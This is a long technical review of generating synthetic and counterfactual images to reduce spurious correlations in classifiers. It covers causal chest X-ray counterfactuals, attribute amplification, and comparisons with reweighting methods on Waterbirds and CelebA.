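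1. **Abduction** infers the noise from the observations. The equation gives 4.1 litres for a typical 70-year-old with an effusion, so her u_v is −0.5. Inverting f gives u_x, which covers everything else about the image, such as the shape of her ribs.
2. **Action** replaces the equation for effusion with "effusion = 0". Her age stays at 70, because effusion isn't one of its causes.
3. **Prediction** runs the equations again with her own noise. Her lung volume becomes 6.5 − 1.4 − 0.5 = 4.6 litres, and f draws the X-ray with that volume, no fluid and the same u_x.

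Reusing her noise makes the counterfactual specific to her. With fresh noise, the result would apply to 70-year-olds without effusions in general, whose lung volume averages 5.1 litres in this example.

Changing her age can affect both the effusion and her lung volume. Since she has an effusion at 70, her u_e must be below 0.5. At 40, she would have one only if u_e were below 0.3, which has a probability of 60% given that it is below 0.5. Her lung volume would then be 4.2 litres with an effusion or 5.2 litres without one. Changing only her lung volume would not affect her age or the effusion, because both are causes of lung volume.

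These answers depend on the assumed graph being correct. Ibrahim and colleagues used the CheXpert X-ray collection, in which patients with effusions have a mean age of 63.1, compared with 58.7 for the others. They acknowledge that this difference doesn't prove that age causes effusions, although they cite clinical evidence for the link. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables.

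### Inverting an image

The hard part is f, because it has to generate an X-ray and also recover the noise behind an existing one. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) built structural causal models from neural networks. For simple attributes it used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, so they recover the noise exactly.

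For images they used a variational autoencoder (VAE) and split the noise into two parts. One is the compressed code z, which captures the broad structure. The other, u, is the pixel detail that the decoder misses. The decoder predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for every pixel, so with pa for the original values of the parents and pa′ for the new ones,

u = (x − μ(z, pa)) / σ(z, pa)

x′ = μ(z, pa′) + σ(z, pa′) × u

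If the spread is constant, this simplifies to

x′ = x + [μ(z, pa′) − μ(z, pa)]

The counterfactual is then the original image plus the difference between two decoded images. VAEs tend to produce blurry images, but this formula keeps the fine detail of the original. The edit fails if the decoder's output doesn't depend on the effusion value, because the two decoded images are then identical and the X-ray stays unchanged.

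Pawlowski and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten digits and brain scans. Their VAE worked at low resolution and produced poor images when sampled at random. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaced this VAE with a hierarchical one, which describes an image using many layers of codes.

They proposed two versions. The first treats the codes as noise, so they stay the same when the parents change. But several codes may explain an image equally well, in which case abduction has no unique answer. The second makes the codes depend on the parents, so a change in effusion also changes the codes. The model infers the noise behind the original codes and reuses it to compute new ones.

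### Testing an edit without the right answer

Nobody can X-ray the same woman on the same day without her effusion, so researchers check whether the edits are consistent. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use three tests that Monteiro and colleagues had developed in 2023:

- Composition: if no attribute changes, the model should return the original image.
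- Reversibility: changing an attribute and then changing it back should also return the original.
- Effectiveness: a classifier trained on real images should recognize the new value and find the other attributes unchanged.

The first two tests use LPIPS, the measure of visual difference between two images. An editor that ignored every instruction would get perfect scores on both but fail the third, so the tests have to be read together. The table gives results for adding or removing effusions in ChestX-ray14. Lower scores are better in the last two columns. RadCF is Xing and colleagues' own model.

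| Model | Successful effusion edits | Sex preserved | Composition error | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE | 99.1% | 77.1% | 0.045 | 0.246 |
| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Image-space flow | 49.7% | 97.7% | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 0.017 | 0.039 |

The effusion classifier almost always predicted the intended label for the hierarchical VAE's images, but the sex classifier got the patient's sex wrong in 23% of them. None of the three tests checks whether the causal graph is correct. A model whose graph had arrows pointing the wrong way could pass them all, as long as its images showed the values given by that graph.

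### Why effective edits can exaggerate other attributes

*Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) found that a hierarchical VAE trained only to model images often failed to make the requested change when editing MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had addressed this problem with counterfactual fine-tuning, which adjusts the generator until fixed classifiers recognize the requested values in its edits.

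However, the classifiers also check attributes that the edit should not change. Suppose a classifier gives a patient's mild effusion a probability of 65%, and the edit is meant to change only the patient's race. Fine-tuning uses the label "effusion" as a target of 100%, so the generator incurs a loss of −log 0.65, or 0.43. It can reduce this loss by making the effusion more obvious, which Xia and colleagues call attribute amplification.

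To fix this, they replace the label with the classifier's prediction for the original X-ray. The target for this patient's effusion is then 65%, while the attribute being edited keeps its hard label. The first three columns of the table give the AUC of classifiers trained on real images and tested on edits. The last column gives the AUC of a classifier trained only on disease (pleural effusion) edits and tested on real images.

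| Images | Effusion, after sex edits | Race, after disease edits | Effusion, after disease edits | Effusion classifier trained on disease edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Edits without fine-tuning | 94.0% | 93.7% | 70.6% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuning with firm labels | 97.8% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuning with soft labels | 94.5% | 93.8% | 98.1% | 90.0% |

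In the first two columns, a score higher than that of real X-rays is a fault, because it means the edit made an unrelated attribute easier to see. Soft labels nearly removed this effect without making the disease edits less effective.

The 30.4% in the last column is worse than guessing, probably because many edits left the effusion unchanged but still received the opposite label, so the classifier learned the task backwards. Even with soft labels, training on disease edits was 4.2 points worse than training on real X-rays. Sex edits were safer. An effusion classifier trained on them scored 94.0% with soft labels, almost as much as with real images, and 89.8% with firm labels.

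Even with soft labels, the method still depends on the classifiers. If the effusion classifier had learned to rely on sex, fine-tuning could reward the generator for changing the patient's sex when the task was to add fluid. The soft target for sex would work against this, but Xia and colleagues didn't test their method on data with a strong spurious correlation.

Guidance can also cause diffusion models to amplify attributes, because it strengthens the effect of everything in the model's input, including attributes that should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) uses separate guidance weights for the attributes that an edit changes and those it should leave alone, without retraining the model.

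Amplification would also matter when edited images are used to train features instead of a classifier. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz et al., 2024) uses counterfactuals in contrastive learning. If an edit exaggerated the effusion and training then made the features of the original and edited X-rays alike, the network would learn to ignore differences in effusion.

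### Holding variables fixed or letting them change

Ibrahim and colleagues compared three ways of setting the other variables after an edit. The table shows what each would do when removing the effusion from the 70-year-old woman's X-ray, using the invented numbers from before.

| Method | Age | Lung volume |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the others fixed | 70 | 3.6 litres |
| Update by association | Redrawn, younger on average | Redrawn, larger on average |
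| Update along the causal graph | 70 | 4.6 litres |

The first method removes the fluid but leaves the patient's lungs compressed. The second makes her younger because it treats age and effusion as affecting each other.

They first tested the methods on coloured digits, for which they had set the causes themselves. In one dataset, the digit influences both its own colour and the background colour. They scored each result by its log-likelihood under the true process, where higher is better. When they changed the digit, its colour scored −2.56 with the other variables fixed, −1.52 by association and −1.51 along the graph. When they changed the digit's colour, which shouldn't affect the background, the background scored −1.15, −2.12 and −1.14 respectively, so only the causal method did well in both tests.

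That advantage depends on having the right causal graph. In another dataset, made up of digits, the thickness of the strokes influences their brightness, which influences their colour. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained the causal model on the same data with the arrows reversed, it did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods in every comparison. They ran this test only on digits, and conclude that one of the simpler methods may be preferable when the graph is uncertain.

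On CheXpert, they used separate classifiers to estimate attributes from the edited X-rays. After an effusion edit, the estimated age was off by an average of 9.7 years with the associative method, 3.5 years with the other attributes held fixed, and 3.8 years with the causal graph. Even the two better methods didn't fully separate the attributes, since changing lung volume also wrongly changed effusion in about 30% of the images.

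### Balancing sex and effusion in CheXpert

To test the images as training data, Ibrahim and colleagues selected CheXpert X-rays so that sex predicted effusion. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men are healthy and 90% of the women have an effusion. The real test set doesn't have this induced correlation.

Each generator was trained on the biased data and then made one synthetic image per training image, with the proportions of effusions in men and women reversed, so the combined set has about as many effusions among men as among women. Some synthetic images were edits of real X-rays. The others showed new patients, generated from freshly sampled attributes and image noise.

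They repeated this with labels for 100%, 20%, 10%, 5% or 1% of the data, for 21 settings in all. The table gives the mean AUC for detecting effusions over all the settings, and the means over bias levels from 0.5 to 0.95 with 100% and with 1% of the data labelled. AUC isn't worst-group accuracy, so these figures don't show how well the classifiers did on the two rare groups, healthy women and men with effusions.

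| Training images | All settings | All labels available | 1% of labels available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased real X-rays only | 78.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% |
| With sampled images, others fixed | 80.7% | 86.8% | 79.1% |
| With sampled images, by association | 82.2% | 86.8% | 80.6% |
| With sampled images, causal graph | 82.3% | 86.4% | 81.0% |
| With edits, others fixed | 79.8% | 86.5% | 76.7% |
| With edits, by association | 81.5% | 87.5% | 78.8% |
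| With edits, causal graph | 81.7% | 87.1% | 79.1% |

The direction of the arrows made almost no difference to these scores. The causal method scored 0.2 points higher than the associative one for sampled images and 0.1 higher for edits. Both did better than holding the other variables fixed, but only when labels were scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the relations between age, effusion and lung volume help a model make up for missing labels.

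The difference may be small partly because sex isn't part of the causal graph. The generator receives it as a separate input, and all three methods balance sex and effusion in the same way. They differ only in how they handle age and lung volume.

Much of the gain doesn't seem to come from removing the bias. At a bias level of 0.5, sex and effusion are already unrelated, yet with 1% of the labels, causal sampling raised AUC from 78.3% to 87.2%. At a bias level of 0.95, it raised AUC by only 3.4 points. With all labels, increasing the bias from 0.5 to 0.95 lowered the ordinary classifier's AUC by 9.6 points, and the best synthetic set recovered 2.5 of them.

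When sex predicted effusion perfectly, AUC was between about 50% and 53%, close to chance, with or without synthetic images. The generators had no images of healthy women or of men with effusions to learn from. The real-versus-synthetic shortcut was also at its strongest, because sex and source together determined the label of every training image. Either could explain the low AUC, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

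Edits worked better than sampled images when all labels were available, but worse when few were. Ibrahim and colleagues found that edits were generally closer to real X-rays, but that sampled images were more varied, especially with few labels. Each edit starts from a labelled X-ray, so a small labelled set limits the variety of edits.

### The effect on different age groups

The choice of method mattered most for age. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on biased CheXpert data with 10% of the labels, tested on MIMIC-CXR, and measured the gap in AUC between the best and worst of five patient age groups. Without synthetic images, the gap was 0.087.

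| Synthetic images | Others fixed | By association | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Edited | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

All six sets narrowed the gap, but the associative method helped least. It tends to make the patient look younger when it generates a healthy image and older when it adds an effusion. Its synthetic images therefore strengthen the link between age and effusion while weakening the one between sex and effusion.

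The other methods avoid this by leaving age unchanged, which doesn't require a causal graph. For edits, holding everything else fixed gave a slightly smaller gap than the causal method. The causal method's gap was nearly as small, and its AUC was higher when labels were scarce. But on MIMIC-CXR itself, AUC ranged only from 0.890 to 0.897 across the six sets, compared with 0.873 without synthetic images.

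### Adapting a pretrained generator

Few hospitals have enough labelled X-rays to train a causal image model from scratch, so Xing and colleagues adapt a pretrained one. Their method, RadCF, uses flow matching, in which a network learns to move an image's compressed code along a path to random noise. RadCF first follows the path forwards with the patient's original attributes to find the corresponding noise, a step called abduction. It then follows the path backwards from that noise with new attributes to generate the counterfactual.

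The model was pretrained on 223,414 CheXpert X-rays and adapted to ChestX-ray14 with LoRA, which trains 24 million parameters instead of 766 million. The autoencoder was also retrained because the two datasets come from different scanners. This reduced the composition error from 0.092 to 0.015.

Adaptation helped much more with edits of sex and view than with edits of effusions. With 5% of the ChestX-ray14 training images, the adapted model succeeded in 91.3% of sex edits, compared with 56.2% for a model trained from scratch. For view (whether the beam enters from the front, AP, or the back, PA), the figures were 99.3% and 68.4%. For effusions, which affect a much smaller part of the image, they were 57.4% and 52.3%.

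Success rates for effusion also depend on which classifier is used to measure them. The full RadCF model's rate was between 32% and 47% with six other classifiers. A training set of such edits would contain many false labels unless a filter removed the failed ones.

Xing and colleagues also adapted RadEdit, a text-to-image model for X-rays, by replacing its text input with attribute values. The adapted model succeeded in 68.2% of effusion edits and preserved the patient's sex in 97.6%. SDXL, which edits from a text prompt, succeeded more often (77.6%) but preserved sex in only 68.0%.

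Abduction was incomplete in RadCF too. The recovered noise should contain no information about the attributes, but in one version of the model a simple classifier predicted the view from this noise with an AUC of 0.967. Xing and colleagues therefore don't claim that their edits show what would have happened to a patient.

### Removing the link between view and effusion

A causal model can recreate a spurious correlation. Patients with severe effusions are less mobile, so radiographers more often take their X-rays lying down, in the AP view. Xing and colleagues include this link in one of their graphs, so removing an effusion sometimes changes the view too. That change may be correct for the patient, but someone training a classifier to ignore the view needs X-rays in which effusion and view are uncorrelated, and should hold the view fixed when editing the effusion.

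For their own augmentation experiment, they built biased training sets in which effusions mostly appear in PA images. The most biased set has 664 PA and 31 AP images with effusions, and 156 PA and 5,053 AP images without them. For each X-ray, they added a copy with the view changed but the same diagnosis.

To measure reliance on the view, they changed the view of test images and counted how often the effusion prediction changed. The table gives results for the most biased set.

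| Training | Predictions that change with the view | AUC on real X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Biased X-rays only | 59.3% | 0.703 |
| Repeating rare-group images | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 65.5% | 0.714 |
| View edits | 11.5% | 0.712 |

The view edits made predictions much more stable, but they hardly improved AUC on real X-rays. Training without edits on unbiased data with about the same number of effusions gave an AUC of 0.841. A classifier that had stopped using the view should have come closer to that. The difference in AUC between AP and PA images was also larger with view edits (0.071) than with repeated rare-group images (0.030), although both figures varied considerably between runs.

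The real-versus-synthetic shortcut could explain this pattern. PA indicates an effusion in the real training images and AP indicates one in the edited copies, so the shortcut would give the right label for 97% of the training set if every edit worked. A network that used it would also appear robust in the test, because when a PA image was edited into an AP one, the network would detect the edit, reverse its rule and make the same prediction.

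Xing and colleagues used different versions of RadCF to edit the training and test images, so that a classifier couldn't score well just by learning one generator's artifacts. But the versions are closely related and may leave similar artifacts. Passing real test images through the generator without changing the view would help show whether the classifier relies on such artifacts. Its predictions would often reverse if it used view and artifacts as a shortcut, and would stay the same if it used neither.

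## What the cases share, and how the gains compare with reweighting

Only Waterbirds and CelebA appear in enough of these studies for a comparison across methods. Most of the papers include one, but they copy many of the scores from one another. The scores in the table below come from each method's own paper where possible. From Fake to Real used other datasets, so its scores come from the rerun by Basu and colleagues. The ERM scores come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the resampling scores come from Sagawa and colleagues.

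SCER, the method of Park and colleagues, is a strong recent competitor that generates no images. It starts from Group DRO's worst-group loss and computes the average feature vector of each group. Within a class, the difference between the averages for water and land points towards the background. On a given background, the difference between the averages for waterbirds and landbirds points towards the bird. SCER minimizes

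L = L_worst + λ_s L_spurious − λ_c L_core

where L_spurious and L_core measure how strongly the last layer's weights follow the background direction and the bird direction.

In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues use generated images only to infer group labels. Their method, Concept DRO, then trains on the real images with Group DRO.

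| Method | Generated images | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Resampling | None | Training and validation | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | None | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | None | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| SCER | None | Training and validation | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| CAMEL | For training | Training and validation | 89.1% | – |
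| From Fake to Real | For training | Validation | 69.5% | 68.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | For training | Training | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| DDB | For training | Validation | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| SAGE | For training | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Concept DRO | To infer labels | None | 88.8% | 88.0% |

CAMEL has no CelebA score because its experiment left out most of the women without blond hair.

Every generative method beats ERM by a wide margin, except From Fake to Real on Waterbirds. But careful use of the real images does about as well or better. Resampling, which repeatedly shows the network the same 56 images of waterbirds on land, scores 88.0% on Waterbirds, level with Clustered DreamBooth. DDB only matches last-layer retraining on that dataset. On CelebA, the best score for a classifier trained on generated images is 85.8%, compared with 88.3% for last-layer retraining, 88.9% for Group DRO and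 91.4% for SCER. Park and colleagues also list 91.4% for ElRep, a 2025 method that penalizes large values in the final features.

The CelebA gaps are small in absolute terms. Of the 180 blond men in the test set, DDB classifies four or five fewer correctly than last-layer retraining and ten fewer than SCER. Sagawa and colleagues give Group DRO's score a sampling error of 2.3 points on CelebA and 1.1 on Waterbirds. Most other papers give only the spread between training runs, which omits this error because every run uses the same test images. But all the methods are tested on the same 180 men, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects them alike, and their order is more reliable than these errors suggest.

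Generation looks best when there are no group labels. Luo and colleagues compare SAGE with MaskTune, which hides the image regions a trained network relies on most, then trains the network further. MaskTune scores 86.4% on Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA, 3.1 and 7.7 points below SAGE. On Waterbirds, however, DISC, which also uses no generated images, comes within 0.8 points of SAGE.

### How much a lead depends on the baseline

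Group DRO's score on Waterbirds varies greatly between papers, so the table gives each new method's lead over both the Group DRO score in its own paper and the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues published.

| New method | Its score | Group DRO in the same paper | Lead | Lead over 91.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCER | 91.2% | 78.6% | 12.6 | −0.2 |
| Background swapping | 93.1% | 82.2% | 10.9 | 1.7 |
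| CAMEL | 89.1% | 83.8% | 5.3 | −2.3 |
| SAGE | 89.5% | 89.9% | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% | 91.4% | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Backgrounds from FLUX.1-Fill | 92.5% | 91.6% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

CAMEL's lead of more than five points becomes a deficit of more than two, and SCER's large lead disappears.

Tuning alone could explain most of this range. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% from Group DRO on Waterbirds. A strong penalty on large weights raised this to 84.6%, and stopping early raised it to 86.0%. Combining the penalty with their correction for group size gave 90.5%, and a wider search over settings gave 91.4%. Running the published algorithm without this search could therefore lower accuracy by up to 14.5 points, which is more than the gain reported for most new methods.

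A baseline can be low for reasons other than poor tuning. Goel and colleagues made the task harder for both CAMEL and Group DRO, so CAMEL might also have scored higher under easier conditions. Its published score is no better than the 91.4% that reweighting can achieve, but only a rerun of both methods under the same conditions could show which is better.

Copying baseline scores from other papers introduces further errors. Luo and colleagues write that their Waterbirds and CelebA baselines come from the original papers, but their 89.9% for Group DRO isn't the original score. Yang and colleagues print the same 89.9%, with the same average accuracy and spreads, so both papers probably copied a later rerun.

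Basu and colleagues list an average of 94.9% over the four CelebA groups for ERM, with 47.8% on the worst group. An unweighted average couldn't exceed 87%, even with perfect scores on the other three groups. The 94.9% matches the average that Sagawa and colleagues calculated by weighting each group by its share of the training data. Basu and colleagues' worst-group figures for ERM and Group DRO also match Sagawa and colleagues' exactly, and those figures are comparable.

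A copied score can also make it impossible to tell what the generated images contributed. Luo and colleagues give 85.3% on Waterbirds and 85.5% on CelebA for ASPIRE's images combined with last-layer retraining. Those scores are 7.6 and 2.8 points below what Kirichenko and colleagues got from last-layer retraining alone. Either the images hurt performance or the retraining worked less well in that experiment.

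ERM's worst-group accuracy also varies. On CelebA, it is 41.1% with Sagawa and colleagues' standard settings but 62.6% in the results that Park and colleagues use. The size of a gain over ERM is therefore not very informative unless both scores come from the same experiment.

### Labels, tuning and outside knowledge

Validation labels are the largest hidden difference between the methods. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labelled validation images for choosing settings should also train on them. By that standard, DDB and last-layer retraining start from similar information. DDB adds a segmentation model, an image generator and a second round of training, but does not improve on last-layer retraining, which is simpler.

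Building a small balanced set also takes more labeling than its size suggests. Last-layer retraining needs only 728 balanced images from CelebA, but these include all 182 blond men in the validation set. Finding them means going through 19,867 portraits, which SAGE avoids.

Unequal tuning can also put the generative methods at a disadvantage. Basu and colleagues used the same learning rate, weight penalty and batch size on every dataset and didn't tune them, because they considered the validation sets too unbalanced. They then compared their results with the best Group DRO model from a thorough search. A similar search might have raised Clustered DreamBooth's scores, but it would also have required group labels on validation images.

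The methods that generate images benefit from outside knowledge that group DRO lacks. All of these classifiers start from a network trained on ImageNet, but the generative methods also use Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about two billion captioned web images, and SAGE uses CLIP to find its clusters. A fairer comparison might be with a classifier that uses the same web-trained models directly. In the experiments with ConfiG on SpuCo Birds, the CLIP teacher was far more accurate on the worst group than the student trained with its help and generated images, although the student is much smaller and takes less compute to run.

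### Generating images to infer the labels

Concept DRO uses this outside knowledge with far fewer images. To tell land from water, Yang and colleagues generated 50 pictures of bamboo and broadleaf trees and 50 of oceans and lakes, with no birds requested. They then:

1. trained an ordinary ERM classifier on Waterbirds and used it to compute the features of the generated pictures
2. fitted a linear classifier that separates the land pictures from the water pictures
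3. scored every real image by how closely its features align with the land direction
4. split the scores into two clusters, which serve as background labels for Group DRO

The inferred labels contain many errors. On Waterbirds, their average precision was 76.3% and their recall 83.9%, and on CelebA both were around 78%. Group DRO still reached 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA when it used these labels for both training and validation. The CelebA score is higher than that of any method in the table that trains its classifier on generated images.

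The final classifier can't learn the real-versus-synthetic shortcut, because it isn't trained on generated images. Artifacts shouldn't mislead the linear classifier much either, since both of its training sets are synthetic.

But the method, unlike SAGE, needs someone who knows the spurious attribute and can describe roughly how it looks in the dataset. With general prompts for "land background" and "water background", worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 53.1%. In the same experiment, prompts for the habitats of landbirds and waterbirds gave 80.1%, and the detailed prompts gave 88.5%. On CelebA, asking for a "person" instead of a "celebrity face" lowered the score from 87.9% to 75.6%.

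### Where the nine cases differ

The main methods in the nine cases differ in how they obtain information about the rare group and in how they combine real and generated images.

| Case | What identifies the missing images | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | Group labels | Real images with their translations |
| Counterfactual Generative Networks | A person's decision that shape defines the class | Real and generated images in each batch |
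| From Fake to Real | Captions naming class and attribute | Generated images, then real ones |
| Inpainted people | Captions naming a gender | Edited photographs only, in the better version |
| DDB | The classifier's losses, with a few rare examples | Mixed, at a very low learning rate |
| DreamBooth models | Group labels | Generated images, then the last layer on real ones |
| SAGE | Clusters of CLIP features | Mixed, then the last layer on generated images |
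| Synthetic patients | Recorded sex, age, skin tone or hospital | Mixed, but generated X-rays only |
| Causal counterfactuals | Recorded attributes and a causal graph | Mixed |

Generating images of a rare group requires knowing both which group is rare and what it looks like. CAMEL uses group labels to identify waterbirds on land as rare, but its generator has only 56 photographs of them to learn from. The generator in From Fake to Real was trained on many images of landscapes and birds, but someone has to specify which combination to generate. Medical projects can rely less on such broad training.

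Keeping real and generated images separate usually worked better than mixing them in studies that compared the two. The gain was 13 points for From Fake to Real on SpuCo Animals and 37 points for Clustered DreamBooth on CelebA. DDB and CAMEL still do well with mixed images, though their training methods may limit how much the classifier uses the difference between real and generated images as a shortcut.

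In most cases, software such as CLIP or the biased classifier checks the generated images, but SAGE adds its images without filtering them. Human reviewers looked only at samples, so nobody knows exactly how many false labels the full training sets contain. Filtering added at most 4.1 points for DDB, less than separate stages added in other cases.

Severe bias can reverse the ranking of the methods. On Waterbirds, Group DRO beats Clustered DreamBooth under milder bias but trails it by 60.7 points at a bias ratio of 99.9%. Last-layer retraining also fell to 15.1%, far behind background swapping, when the training set had no rare-group images.

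The network had probably learned the birds despite that low score, since a similar network in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests still recognized them on grey backgrounds. The score may have been low because the last layer had no balanced data to learn from. On Waterbirds, the balanced set contains 266 real images from the two rare groups. Before building a generator for a severely biased dataset, it would be worth checking whether someone can collect a few hundred such images.

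### Retrieving real images instead

Stable Diffusion learned what gulls and forests look like from photographs, and someone with access to those photographs could train a classifier on them directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested this alternative by comparing images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images from LAION-2B, the collection of two billion captioned images used to train the model.

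The comparison rests on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. It implies that a generator trained only on LAION-2B can't add information about the world that LAION-2B lacks, though it may present the information LAION-2B does contain in a more useful form. Earlier studies had compared generated images of relevant subjects with general web images, so their results mixed the effect of generation with the effect of choosing relevant images.

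Geng and colleagues found real images either by searching captions for class names or by searching for images and captions whose CLIP features matched the class. They used CLIP to select the best 30% of the real images and the best 30% of the generated ones, then fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on each set. The five tasks were ImageNet, textures, flowers, cars and aircraft. The table gives accuracy on aircraft models after they fitted a new last layer to that task's own training images.

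| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated images | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated images | 70.7% |
| 139,000 retrieved images | 82.7% |

Matching 15,000 retrieved images took 500,000 generated ones, about 33 times as many. Retrieved images did at least as well as the same number of generated ones on all five tasks. Generating more images didn't reliably help elsewhere. On ImageNet, flowers and cars, larger synthetic sets lowered accuracy when the encoder classified images without a new last layer.

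To find out why, they added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which gives a real picture the generator's artifacts while keeping most of its content. On aircraft, any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, it had little effect until the noise strength reached 0.5, halfway to pure noise. Even at that strength, the treated photographs were much better training images than fully generated ones. The gap therefore comes partly from artifacts and partly from wrong content. Generated pictures of an Airbus A320, for example, often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels.

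Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set also lowered accuracy. The generated set had equal numbers for each class, so the network could infer little about an image's label from the fact that it was synthetic. Mixing can evidently lower accuracy even when the network has little opportunity to use the real-versus-synthetic shortcut.

The encoders trained on 500,000 generated and 15,000 retrieved aircraft images were both roughly 72% accurate with a new last layer fitted to real photographs. Without that layer, their accuracy was 28.9% and 39.5%, respectively. The encoder trained on generated images had learned useful features but not the details that distinguish one aircraft from another. This supports fitting the last layer to real images, as Basu and colleagues do. SAGE does the reverse, which may be safer with two broad classes than with many similar ones.

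Geng and colleagues measured overall accuracy and left robustness and fairness to later work, so they don't show that retrieval would help a rare group. Retrieval would probably help with blond men, who must appear in many captioned photographs. But retrieved portraits would differ from CelebA's in framing and quality. If most of them showed blond men, a classifier could use those differences as a shortcut, as it can with a generator's artifacts.

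Retrieval can't help when the collection has no suitable images or isn't available, as with many medical datasets. Geng and colleagues suggest that generators may be most valuable for combinations that are rare or missing in the generator's training data. Generators are also least reliable for these combinations. Stable Diffusion, for example, put ponds behind waterbirds that were meant to be on land.

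No later study seems to have addressed this control directly. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports a more favourable result for generated images. Its classifiers outperformed those trained on real ImageNet pictures by up to 15% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, two test sets of artworks and drawings. But ImageNet is mostly photographs, while a web-trained generator has presumably learned from many drawings. Retrieving those drawings and training on them might have given the same advantage.

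### Newer generators

SAGE, the DreamBooth models and From Fake to Real were scored using images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 and a ResNet-50 classifier, a network from 2015. Yadav and colleagues provide one worst-group test of a newer generator, FLUX, which they used to make backgrounds. On Waterbirds, training with these backgrounds barely beat last-layer retraining.

Newer generators may not produce better training data when they generate whole images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* tests each classifier on real photographs and on new images from the generator that made its training data.

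| Generator of the training images | Accuracy on its own pictures | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The classifiers learned the newer generators' pictures very well, so poor training doesn't explain their failure on photographs. The classes are easier to separate in those pictures. Someone who judges a synthetic rare group by a classifier's accuracy on held-out synthetic examples could therefore choose the worse generator. The study didn't measure worst-group accuracy. It also didn't fine-tune the generators on the target dataset, which might narrow the gap.

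### Costs

The methods that only reweight or retrain take little compute. Sagawa and colleagues report that Group DRO takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. Most of its compute goes to retraining the network for each combination of settings. Kirichenko and colleagues tune a single setting, the strength of a penalty on the last layer's weights. After computing the features, they could fit that layer to 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics card.

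Papers on generation usually report hardware and image counts instead of total compute. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two consumer graphics cards (RTX 4090) and did everything else on one. With their settings of 100 passes through the training images and four images per card at each step, fine-tuning on CelebA would take about two million steps. SAGE then generates 162,770 images, one for each real image.

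Concept DRO needs only 100 images. Basu and colleagues generated 20,000 for each dataset, after fitting 12 DreamBooth models for Waterbirds and 80 for CelebA. The inpainting study made 60 versions of each of its 28,487 training photographs, about 1.7 million images in total, and kept two per photograph.

Labelling may take less work than any of these except Concept DRO. At five seconds an image, one person could label the backgrounds of the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images in under two hours, and the gender of each person in CelebA's validation set in about 28 hours. Last-layer retraining needs no other group labels.
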